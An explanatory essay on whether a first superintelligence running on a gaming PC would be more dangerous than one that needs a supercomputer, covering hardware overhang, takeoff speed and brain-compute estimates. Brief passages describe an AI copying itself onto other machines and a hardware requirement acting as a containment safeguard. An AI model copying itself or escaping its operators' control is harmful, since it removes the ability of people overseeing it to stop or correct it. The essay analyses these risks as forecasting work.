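# How the hardware on which a first superintelligence appears could change its danger

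## The two hardware settings and the terms needed to compare them

A superintelligence is an AI, not yet built, that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Most writing on its possible dangers is about its goals and whether people could correct them. A smaller literature is about the hardware it would run on. The same level of ability could come from very efficient software on modest hardware or from inefficient software on enormous amounts of hardware, and the two might not be equally dangerous.

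In the desktop case, the first superintelligence runs on a gaming PC. Millions of people own a comparable machine, and data centres hold the equivalent of many more. In the supercomputer case, a system of exactly the same ability needs most of one of the largest computing clusters on Earth, and only one or two clusters are big enough.

The two systems would score the same on a test given on their first day, but they would differ in what could happen afterwards. Somebody could copy the desktop system onto other machines in an afternoon, and the system might be able to do so itself, whereas the supercomputer system has at most one other place to go. An operator who wants to stop the supercomputer system knows which building to cut the power to. If the desktop software leaks, anyone with a good PC can run it, while only a government or a very rich company could use software that needs a whole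 cluster. It is harder to guess which system would improve itself faster. The desktop system can grow by moving to a larger machine. The supercomputer system has no larger machine to move to, but its software is inefficient, so there may be more room to improve it by rewriting it.

### Compute, memory, training and running

"Compute" is the field's word for computation as a resource. The usual unit for an amount of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed as the number of these operations it performs per second.

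Memory is a separate limit. A modern AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer must keep where its processor can reach them quickly. Too little memory may prevent a model from running, whereas too few FLOP/s only slows it down. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 study of chess programs, points out that older 32-bit processors can use at most 4 gigabytes of memory, so larger models cannot run on them. A superintelligence on a desktop would therefore need to fit in the machine's memory as well as run fast enough on its processor.

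Developers use computation both to train models and to run them. Training creates a model by adjusting its parameters over a huge body of examples. Running the finished model, which engineers call "inference," means using it. Neural networks, the kind of software behind nearly all current AI, take orders of magnitude more computation to train than to run. Both cases here concern only the hardware that runs the model. A superintelligence that runs on a desktop could still have been trained on a giant cluster, in which case very few people could build one but a great many could use it.

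AI in late 2026 falls somewhere between the two cases. Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their day, on very large clusters, then run many copies of each model at once, each on a small part of the hardware. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer devrandom, estimates that if something like today's language models reached human-level ability, the hardware that trained it could run millions of copies at once. On that estimate, developers would need the cluster to create the system, but a single copy would need far less hardware to run.

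### Equal ability from opposite mixes

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that software gets from a given amount of computation. It has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* estimates, with great uncertainty, that the computation a language model's main training phase needs to reach a given level of performance has shrunk about threefold each year.

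Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI used this idea to convert expected algorithmic progress into the equivalent increase in training compute. Tom Davidson adopted the measure in a report on the speed of AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his example, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Both apply the measure to training, but the same multiplication works for running a model, where it makes the two cases easy to compare. The figures below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

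| | Hardware in use (FLOP/s) | Relative algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop case | 10¹⁴ | 1,000,000 | 10²⁰ |
| Supercomputer case | 10²⁰ | 1 | 10²⁰ |
| Desktop software moved to the supercomputer | 10²⁰ | 1,000,000 | 10²⁶ |

The first two rows are equal. The third shows why the hardware difference matters, since the two systems stay equal only while each remains on the machine where it started. The extra factor of a million could go into more copies, faster thought or a larger mind. The desktop software has to be about a million times more efficient, which would take between twelve and thirteen years at Epoch AI's rate of a threefold gain each year. That rate describes training, so the compute needed to run a system may not fall at the same pace.

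Chess programs have reached about the same strength with simple algorithms on powerful hardware and with better algorithms on much weaker hardware. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It used algorithms that are simple by present standards and 480 special-purpose chess chips, and it filled two boxes, each the size of a large refrigerator, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*. The experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang* pitted Stockfish 8, a much later program, against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs in 10,000 simulated matches. The experiment slowed Stockfish by capping the number of positions it could search in a game. Its strength fell to Kasparov's rating, about 2,850 on chess's Elo scale, at 68 million instructions a second. Intel's 486 at 100 MHz, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, manages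 about 70 million. An ordinary desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts the same software's rating at about 3,000 on a typical PC of 1997.

The gap between old and new chess software is equivalent to a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, or roughly ten years of hardware progress. That is far less than a million, and the experimenter suspected that the factor would stay below 1,000 however good the programs became, because a very slow machine limits what any program can do. The result for the 486 also relies on converted benchmarks and assumes a constant amount of memory, which the old machine may not have had. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network and so is more like current AI, handled slow hardware considerably worse than Stockfish did. The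 chess results show that better software can substitute for a supercomputer, but they give little support to the idea that it can do so by an arbitrarily large factor.

The trade between hardware and software may not work smoothly for intelligence in general. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, an agenda from a group that studies AI forecasting, calls it plausible that many combinations of hardware and software give the same performance, but lists ways this could fail. Performance might depend heavily on training data or on exactly which kind of hardware improved, or the trade might vary too much between problems for a general curve to be useful. Davidson's framework also leaves out data. Equal effective compute is therefore best treated as a theoretical way to hold ability fixed while the hardware varies.

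### Bostrom's relation and the speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of its speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, sets out his central relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

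Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to improve the system by a given amount. The system's intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to optimization power (O) divided by recalcitrance (R): dI/dt = O/R.

If human researchers supply a steady effort (O) and the problem stays equally hard (constant recalcitrance, R), intelligence (I) grows linearly. Once the system does most of the research on itself, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, effort grows with intelligence. If O = cI, where c is a constant, and R stays fixed, then dI/dt = (c/R)I, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If R instead rises in proportion to I, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth is linear again. If R is inversely proportional to I, dI/dt is proportional to the square of I, and the solution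 reaches infinity at a finite date. The equation therefore can't be used to predict growth without an assumption about how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom also never defines intelligence in a measurable way, so the equation is a way to organize the argument more than a model to fit to data.

Bostrom expected effort to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall. One reason he gave was that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. This fits the desktop case well. In the supercomputer case, the project already uses most of the best machine available, so it would have to wait for someone to build more hardware. A participant in the reading group's discussion doubted that such an easy gain would still be available. If extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers should have been using a lot of it well before their system reached human level. Someone replied that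 weaker systems might be unable to use the extra resources at all, but conceded that one would then have to explain why the ability to use them would arrive all at once.

Bostrom divides takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. Two categories are enough to compare the hardware cases, so from here on "fast" means a takeoff lasting days to months and "slow" means one lasting years or decades.

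Davidson measures takeoff over a different period, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. His simulations gave a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years. He guessed that the later step, from AI that equals human professionals at nearly everything to superintelligence, would take less than a year. The same future can therefore contain a takeoff of several years by Davidson's measure, followed at its end by a takeoff of several months by Bostrom's measure.

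Scarce hardware also affects the two definitions of takeoff differently. Davidson counts a task as automated only when there is enough compute to run enough copies to replace the people doing it. A single system on the world's only sufficient cluster would not meet that condition, however capable it was, so a hardware shortage lengthens takeoff in Davidson's sense almost by definition. A shortage lengthens takeoff in Bostrom's sense only if it slows the growth of the system's own intelligence, and the claim that it would do so needs a separate argument.

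### What "hardware overhang" means

The spare capacity in the desktop case is usually called "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang", but people use these terms for several different things. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers had no agreed definition and recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. As soon as one such system exists, there are probably many. In the opposite situation, the software comes before the hardware to run it is cheap, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare. These are very nearly the desktop and supercomputer cases, and Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's argument that an early superintelligence would rise more slowly depends on the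 same contrast.

Bostrom's use is close to this, but he also describes how the spare hardware could accumulate. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, suppose that chips keep improving on schedule while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very difficult. Each year of delay adds cheap hardware, so when the software arrives, AIs can copy themselves across it and soon outnumber people. In a later chapter of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 27* summarizes, he expected a larger overhang to bring a faster intelligence explosion, less time to respond, less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI can reach, and better prospects for small projects that may care less about safety. He saw one possible benefit, a higher chance that a single power ends up in charge and can settle matters without a struggle.

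LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing hardware far more efficiently than the old ones did, so a human-level AI can run on a small fraction of the hardware that is easily available. The spare capacity is the same as in AI Impacts' account, but a sudden software discovery makes it usable, without the need for a long accumulation of chips.

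The post that recommends tabooing the term offers a different sense as its best candidate for a standard one, in which there is an overhang to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. This sense is about making better models, while AI Impacts' sense is about running a model that already exists, and there can be an overhang in one sense but not the other. For example, a company might train a model on a tenth of the chips it could get, which is a large overhang in the training sense, and find that each copy takes so much hardware to run that there can only ever be a handful.

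From here on, "hardware overhang" means, as AI Impacts defines it, existing hardware beyond what the first powerful system needs that someone could turn over to it at once. devrandom also prefers this definition because it matches the original use. By this standard, the desktop case has an enormous overhang and the supercomputer case has almost none.

That leaves out one kind of slack, which a commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* called a "post-AGI" overhang (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI). It is the difference between how much intelligence the first AGI gets out of its hardware and how much it could get out of the same hardware after improving its own software for a while. This overhang might be large in the supercomputer case, since software that barely fits on the world's largest machine is unlikely to be the best possible. A system that starts with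 no spare hardware could therefore free up plenty by improving its software, without any new chips.

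## The argument that an early superintelligence would rise more slowly

At a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. By a "singularity" they meant a takeoff that begins when AI reaches human level and starts to improve itself. They argued that scarce hardware would slow the growth of the first powerful AI. Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, and Sandberg worked at Oxford. Sandberg (2010) summarized the talk on his blog the next day, in *Why early singularities are softer*.

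### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from an argument that several AI researchers had used to forecast human-level AI. In Sandberg's version it runs:

1. Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in chips, will make processors as powerful as a human brain cheap by about 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, researchers will need at most 30 years to build an AI that matches people.
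3. That AI will set off an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design better AIs.
4. The explosion will therefore come by 2070.

The conference paper allows only two decades for the software and concludes that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was one of the argument's proponents. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) claimed that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get faster machines. In thirty years of work on computer vision, 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) had been enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex grey patterns, and 100 MIPS to follow a moderately unpredictable road. Programs could read printed text well at about 10 MIPS, using features that programmers had written by hand, and past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec estimated the human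 brain's power at about 100 million MIPS by scaling up from the retina, and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

Sandberg found premise 1 "pretty plausible" and premise 3 moderately plausible. Critics usually attack premise 2, because someone can own a powerful computer without knowing how to write an intelligent program for it. Even some who expected an intelligence explosion avoided relying on premise 2. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, thought an explosion was likely to follow human-level AI but declined to assume that hardware trends determine software progress.

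Shulman and Sandberg spent much of the talk on whether better hardware had improved AI. They found a real link, though it was weak in many fields. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and the automated evolution of new algorithms. They had also made larger datasets usable and, less directly, drawn more clever people into computer science. But software improvements often gave bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved on anything like that scale.

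That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has a scale that could measure a billionfold gain in intelligence. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses chess ratings since the 1980s to illustrate sharply diminishing returns from computing power. But if each doubling of compute adds a fixed number of rating points, the gain from a billionfold increase in compute will look disappointing even when hardware accounts for all the progress.

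The date of the talk also matters, because some of what looked like a shortage of ideas in 2010 was a shortage of hardware. Dettmers (2015) observed that solid ideas in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, dated from the 1990s, but the computers of the time were too slow to make them feasible. Progress became rapid once researchers used graphics processors.

### Two limits and two kinds of takeoff

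Shulman and Sandberg asked what hardware would be available when AI reaches human level if premise 2 were true, and what would be available if it were false, so they did not have to decide whether it was true.

If premise 2 is right, hardware is the main constraint on researchers, and they will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough machine. Sandberg imagined a project running on the future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer then on the way. Such a project would have little computing power left to run more copies of the AI, so an intelligence explosion could go no faster than new hardware arrived.

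If premise 2 is wrong, researchers are waiting for ideas, and spare hardware builds up in the meantime, as in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's account. The project that writes the program can then immediately run many copies of it, or a faster or larger version.

Both cases rest on the assumption that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware it gets, whether the hardware goes into speed, intellectual power or extra copies. More effective intelligence then means a bigger and faster explosion. An optimist about software should therefore expect an early singularity that at first grows "just" as fast as Moore's law, while a pessimist should expect a late, very sharp one. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

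Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, drew the same inference. She wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, and that if they were right, by the time the software existed there might be enough hardware to run AIs far faster than human speed.

Shulman had already described one way the amount of hardware could matter so much, in a 2008 guest post for a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a project that simulates human researchers' brains on computers and has them work on making the simulation need less computing power. Each improvement lets the same hardware run more researchers. If the project has little hardware, an improvement adds only a few, and the growing difficulty of finding the next one may cancel the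 gain. With a large stock of hardware, the same improvement adds enough researchers to speed up further progress. Shulman thought that ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would produce an immediate explosion, and that much less than that amount would make self-improvement very slow. Both results depend on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which he did not estimate.

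Sandberg called the argument he and Shulman made in 2010 "pretty general" and "maybe not too deep". In a survey the same year, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he noted a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He and Shulman argued that one of two takeoffs would be sharper, but they gave no growth rate for either.

The argument also concerns human-level AI. A project whose human-level AI uses all of a supercomputer must find more hardware or better software before it has a superintelligence, and that delay would give people time. In the supercomputer case, the AI using the whole machine is already a superintelligence. Scarce hardware might still limit its further growth, but it would already have a dangerous level of ability.

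### What a delay does to the number of copies

A simple calculation shows how an overhang builds up. Suppose a project's budget would buy exactly enough hardware to run one human-level AI today, if only someone had the software, and the software arrives T years late. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every D years, the same budget will then run

N = 2^(T/D)

copies. With a doubling every two years and a delay of 20 years there are ten doublings, and N is 1,024. Moravec reported a doubling time of two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. The table adds a much slower rate for comparison.

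| Doubling time | Copies after 5 years | Copies after 10 years | Copies after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| 18 months | 10 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| 2 years | 6 | 32 | about 1,000 |
| 5 years | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The calculation holds the budget and the software's efficiency fixed. A project that could spend ten times as much at the end of the delay would have ten times as many copies.

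If chips improve as slowly as in the bottom row, even a 20-year delay leaves only a small overhang, which is a problem for the claim that a late takeoff must be sharp. Human-level AI might also need far more computation than comparisons with the brain suggest. Researchers could then have the right ideas and still wait decades for a big enough machine. That takeoff would be late but still limited by hardware, so by Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning it would be smooth. Anyone who doubts premise 1 can therefore consistently expect a late and smooth transition. Sandberg didn't doubt it, and said the optimism of the semiconductor industry's latest roadmap had amazed him.

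An overhang can also build up when hardware is the limit, because people may not want to run an expensive mind. Moravec expected the top supercomputers to be powerful enough for a human-level mind by about 2008, but he didn't expect anyone to use them for one. He asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when there were millions of real humans to hire. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. By then, a $20 million machine could run 20,000 of them. Similarly, Shulman reasoned in his 2008 post that once a simulated researcher cost less to run than a skilled human's salary, a government that devoted a large share of its country's server farms to them could run many millions at once.

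This objection is weaker for a superintelligence than for a human-level AI. Moravec thought owners would keep supercomputers for urgent problems that nothing cheaper could solve. A superintelligence would be useful for such problems, so somebody might well give it a whole cluster.

A thousand times the hardware could run a thousand copies of an AI researcher, but research need not go a thousand times as fast. Sandberg explained the slow progress of AI software by serial bottlenecks, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. He doubted that 10,000 people researching for one year could beat 1,000 people researching for ten, and pointed out that researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. If that is true of human researchers, it should be largely true of copies of an AI researcher. Running the AI faster would help more than running more copies,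 and since AI experiments are themselves computations, spare hardware could shorten some of the waiting. Even so, if serial bottlenecks explain why the software came late, they are also a reason to expect a less violent explosion once it arrives.

### Why they thought a sharp transition dangerous

Sandberg described a scenario in which AI research disappoints for decades until the right insights and experiments come together, and an intelligence explosion follows almost at once. Most societies would be unprepared, and there would be little time to make the AIs docile. Whoever moved first would gain a large advantage, which would tempt every project to compromise on safety. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, reported a related worry that the change could be too fast for humans to deliberate about at length or supervise.

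If growth has to wait for new chips, scarce hardware would give people more time to test the system and prepare, but it would do less to reduce the temptation to race. The owner of the only sufficient cluster has a first-mover advantage, because no rival can run a comparable system until somebody builds another cluster or makes the software run on less hardware. A project that expects this advantage has reason to hurry before the AI exists, even if the AI would grow slowly afterwards.

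Sandberg saw that a late, sharp transition would be very hard to prepare for. He suggested institutions that would recognize the risk, restrain the spread of the technology and limit arms races, and he mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law. But years of slow progress would lead most people to think a breakthrough unlikely, and so see little reason to pay for protection against one. He also considered setting off a hardware-limited transition earlier, an idea that others later developed into a case for building AI sooner.

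### An AGI in 1999

In a 2022 LessWrong thread titled *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, a commenter asked whether an AGI built in 1999 or 2009 would have been better than one that arrives in 2029 and can run on dozens or even billions of machines. In this scenario, the earlier AGI needs a specialized, expensive supercomputer, and only one or two such machines exist. It either cannot spread itself across ordinary PCs and servers or becomes less than twice as capable by doing so.

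The respondent replied that a planet without a hardware overhang is much safer, but that the benefit depends on how long researchers would take to build more of the supercomputers or rewrite the code for conventional machines. If this took years or decades, people could experiment with AGI in relative safety. If it took months, the respondent expected the world to end in about 2000 or 2010 instead.

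At Moravec's prices, the AGI of 1999 would fill a $20 million supercomputer. A $1,000 machine could run the same software once price-performance had improved 20,000-fold. If price-performance doubles every two years, that takes a little over 14 doublings, or about 29 years. That would be 2028, almost exactly when the other AGI arrives. If nobody improved the software, people would have nearly three decades with a rare and immobile system. A hundredfold gain in software efficiency would remove about 13 of those years, and a 20,000-fold gain in six months would remove almost all of them.

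The thought experiment also assumes that the AGI cannot run well across many ordinary computers, which would do the most to relieve the scarcity of suitable machines. An AGI that could do this would not be confined to one or two machines, even in 1999. The need for a supercomputer is a safeguard only while neither the AGI nor its developers can make the software run elsewhere.

### Software that researchers find with hardware

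Shulman and Sandberg treat hardware and software as alternative limits, but AI researchers find better software partly by running experiments on computers. According to Dettmers, the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the software for strong AI to take longer than the hardware because people could develop it only once fast computers were available. Sandberg's own list of what hardware had done for AI includes larger datasets and the evolution of new algorithms.

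If more compute speeds up the search for software, a very long delay after hardware becomes plentiful is less likely. As chips get cheaper, researchers can try more ideas, so the 20-year delay in the worked example might be only ten years. At a two-year doubling time, that would cut the overhang from about 1,000 copies to 32.

A hardware limit might, however, end more abruptly than Shulman and Sandberg expected. Ideas can pile up while machines are too slow to test them. Once faster machines arrive, researchers can work through many old ideas quickly, as they did when graphics processors made deep learning practical. A transition that had waited for hardware could then begin with a burst of software progress.

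Another participant in the 2022 thread doubted that hardware was still a limit. His best guess was that a "massive hardware overhang" already existed, meaning that with the right algorithms, a modest amount of money and chips would be enough for superhuman AGI. Apart from the research itself, he saw no bottleneck that would add years or decades to the wait. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* makes a similar argument from a low estimate of the hardware an AGI needs. If that estimate is right, the time for a smooth, hardware-limited transition has already passed. How much weight these views deserve depends on how much computation a human-level mind requires.

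### Weaker systems on the same hardware

Spare hardware would also be available to AIs that come slightly before the first human-level one. Suppose the first human-level AI appears in 2040. A program with somewhat worse algorithms or poorer training data might have run on the same plentiful chips in 2039, and an even weaker one in 2038. Each program would have been a little more capable than the one before, so AI would have improved quickly, but in steps that people could observe.

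Strictly speaking, the overhang would remain despite these earlier programs, because an owner whose chips are busy running the 2039 program could replace it with the 2040 program very quickly. But the earlier programs would remove much of the surprise and some of the leader's advantage, since governments would have seen what a thousand copies of a slightly weaker AI could do, and rivals would have comparable systems of their own.

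The reasoning fails if a single insight separates programs that can make good use of the hardware from programs that can't. The 2039 program, without the insight, would gain little from a thousand machines, while the 2040 program would gain the full amount. Sandberg's scenario of decades of disappointment followed by a breakthrough assumes something close to this. The evidence he and Shulman gathered is less clear. They thought important algorithmic inventions were rare, which fits a sudden threshold, but the gains they reported in chess, text processing and vision came without anyone reaching human-level AI.

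### Hard to train but cheap to run

In Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case, one machine is barely large enough for one AI. With neural networks, a developer may need that machine only for training. Moravec foresaw this in 1998, when he pictured large factory computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's processor, that would train programs under human supervision and then copy the results into vast numbers of robots. Even if hardware limited the creation of such a program, the factory computer alone would have enough computing power to run about 1,000 copies once training ended.

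The gap could be much larger. *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page about his forecasts, notes that available processing power reached his projection for 2010 two years early, yet human-level AI did not follow. It suggests as one possible explanation that he underestimated the computation needed for training. It cites Ajeya Cotra's estimate that a program needing 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run might take about 10³³ FLOP to train. To finish that training in one year, a cluster would have to perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Going by processing speed alone, it could then run about three billion copies of the finished program.

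That is not a reliable forecast, since the training figure is extremely uncertain, but a much smaller gap would still matter. devrandom estimated millions of copies for systems like today's language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

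The takeoff would therefore be gentle in the way Shulman and Sandberg described only if hardware were scarce during development and each copy needed so much computing power that the cluster that trained it could not run many more.

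## How much hardware a human-level mind needs

The desktop case requires a program that can produce superintelligence within the speed and memory of a gaming PC. Nobody knows the minimum hardware needed for that. Researchers have instead estimated how much computing power would be enough to match one human brain. If a good PC has that much, a human-level AI could in principle run on machines people already own, and a superintelligence might not need much more. If matching the brain takes thousands of times more computing power than a PC has, the desktop case depends on software far more efficient than the brain.

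No estimate of the hardware a human-level mind needs can rule out that the first superintelligence will run on a supercomputer, because a program can always use more computing power than necessary. Deep Blue, for example, used far more hardware than better chess software would have needed.

### The brain as an upper bound

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks could replace the steel. That many bricks would then be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. Similarly, if some amount of computation can reproduce everything a brain does, a human-level AI needs no more than that and could need much less. A low estimate of that amount therefore supports the desktop case, but a high one doesn't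 rule it out.

Matching one person is still well short of superintelligence. An AI could get further by using more hardware than a brain's worth, or by using the same amount better. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano supported the second possibility by pointing out that a chess program with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's can play much better than any human. Superhuman chess probably takes a network of fewer than 50 million parameters, whereas a honeybee has about a billion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Christiano found it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could outcompete people at both. But he also thought that people clearly use their brains more effectively in science than in chess, and that nobody knows how much more.

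Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts the operations needed to model the brain's signals.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up. Moravec's retina-based figure, equal to 10¹⁴ instructions a second, is an example.
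- The limit method uses physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second.
- The communication method starts from how much information moves around the brain. AI Impacts used it to get between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a result that Carlsmith had not checked.

He relied mostly on the first. The retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, and the physical limit is so high that it excludes very little.

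### Counting the brain's operations

A neuron sends a signal by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to its synapses and affects the neurons on the other side. The mechanistic estimate multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so Carlsmith took the number of synapses to be between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

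Carlsmith used an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Several earlier estimates assumed an average of about 100, a rate that some neurons can exceed. But according to a 2003 calculation he cites, an average of just 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may also exaggerate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

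The last number is the least certain. In a simple model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. Real synapses sometimes fail to transmit, and their effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. One researcher budgeted 40 FLOP for that rise and fall alone. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP to cover such complications.

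| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. The simplest models need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron and a detailed classic one needs about a million, which for 100 billion neurons gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s again. The upper end of Carlsmith's estimate for learning is also 10¹⁷. Adding the three together would give roughly three times as much as one alone, but he thought the inputs too rough for that difference to be meaningful. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

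The range could be too low. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Single neurons may also do more computation than simple models assume. One team trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and running that network takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 10²¹ FLOP/s.

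The estimate could also be much too high, because neurons may be the wrong level at which to count. Carlsmith imagines applying his method to a computer chip that nobody understands. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10¹⁴, so the method overshoots by a factor of 200,000. It may overshoot for the brain too, since large groups of neurons often seem to represent the same thing. In one study, about ten variables were enough to describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons.

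Neuroscientists don't yet know which error is larger. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

### Down to one gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work on the same principles as the brain, started from Carlsmith's numbers in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He asked what hardware could run an AI that did science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 would be enough. The 4090 was then a top consumer graphics card, or GPU (a chip that does many calculations in parallel), and Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 of them, mostly to individuals. He raised the probability to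 85% for a high-end gaming PC bought in 2033 if the AI was allowed to run as slowly as a fifth of human speed.

Byrnes cut Carlsmith's range, partly because he thought 10¹⁴ synapses was a much better guess than 10¹⁵, which seemed to come from an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation that rounded several figures up. He also preferred a firing rate closer to 0.1 per second than 1, so he estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. He then allowed one FLOP per spike, citing a model in which the signals inside a neuron amount to a few ANDs and ORs, which take less than a FLOP.

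Byrnes then distinguished simulating the brain from doing what it does. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful imitation run in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster than the console, but less faithful imitations had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. By analogy, Byrnes thought that programmers who understood the brain's learning methods could implement them with perhaps a hundredth of the computation needed to simulate neurons. He admitted that he gave no justification for that number.

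The estimate depends more on the allowance of one FLOP per spike than on the factor of 100 that cleverer programming might save. Without that saving, one FLOP for each of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes per second gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ that an RTX 4090 can perform. If the saving is real, the card has a large margin. With Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs per spike and no saving, the requirement would be 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 12 to 120 cards.

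### How much a mind has to remember

Carlsmith deliberately left memory out and warned that his figures alone could not show which actual computers would be good enough. Byrnes separately estimated how much memory a human-level mind needs.

He began with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at full precision. He guessed that they could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes. He also guessed that GPT-3 stores 100 times as much information about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on as any person does, so a person would store about 1 gigabyte of it. If roughly a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds that kind of knowledge, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that storing 100 bits every second for 25 years also comes to about 10 gigabytes, though that rate seemed to him too high, if anything.

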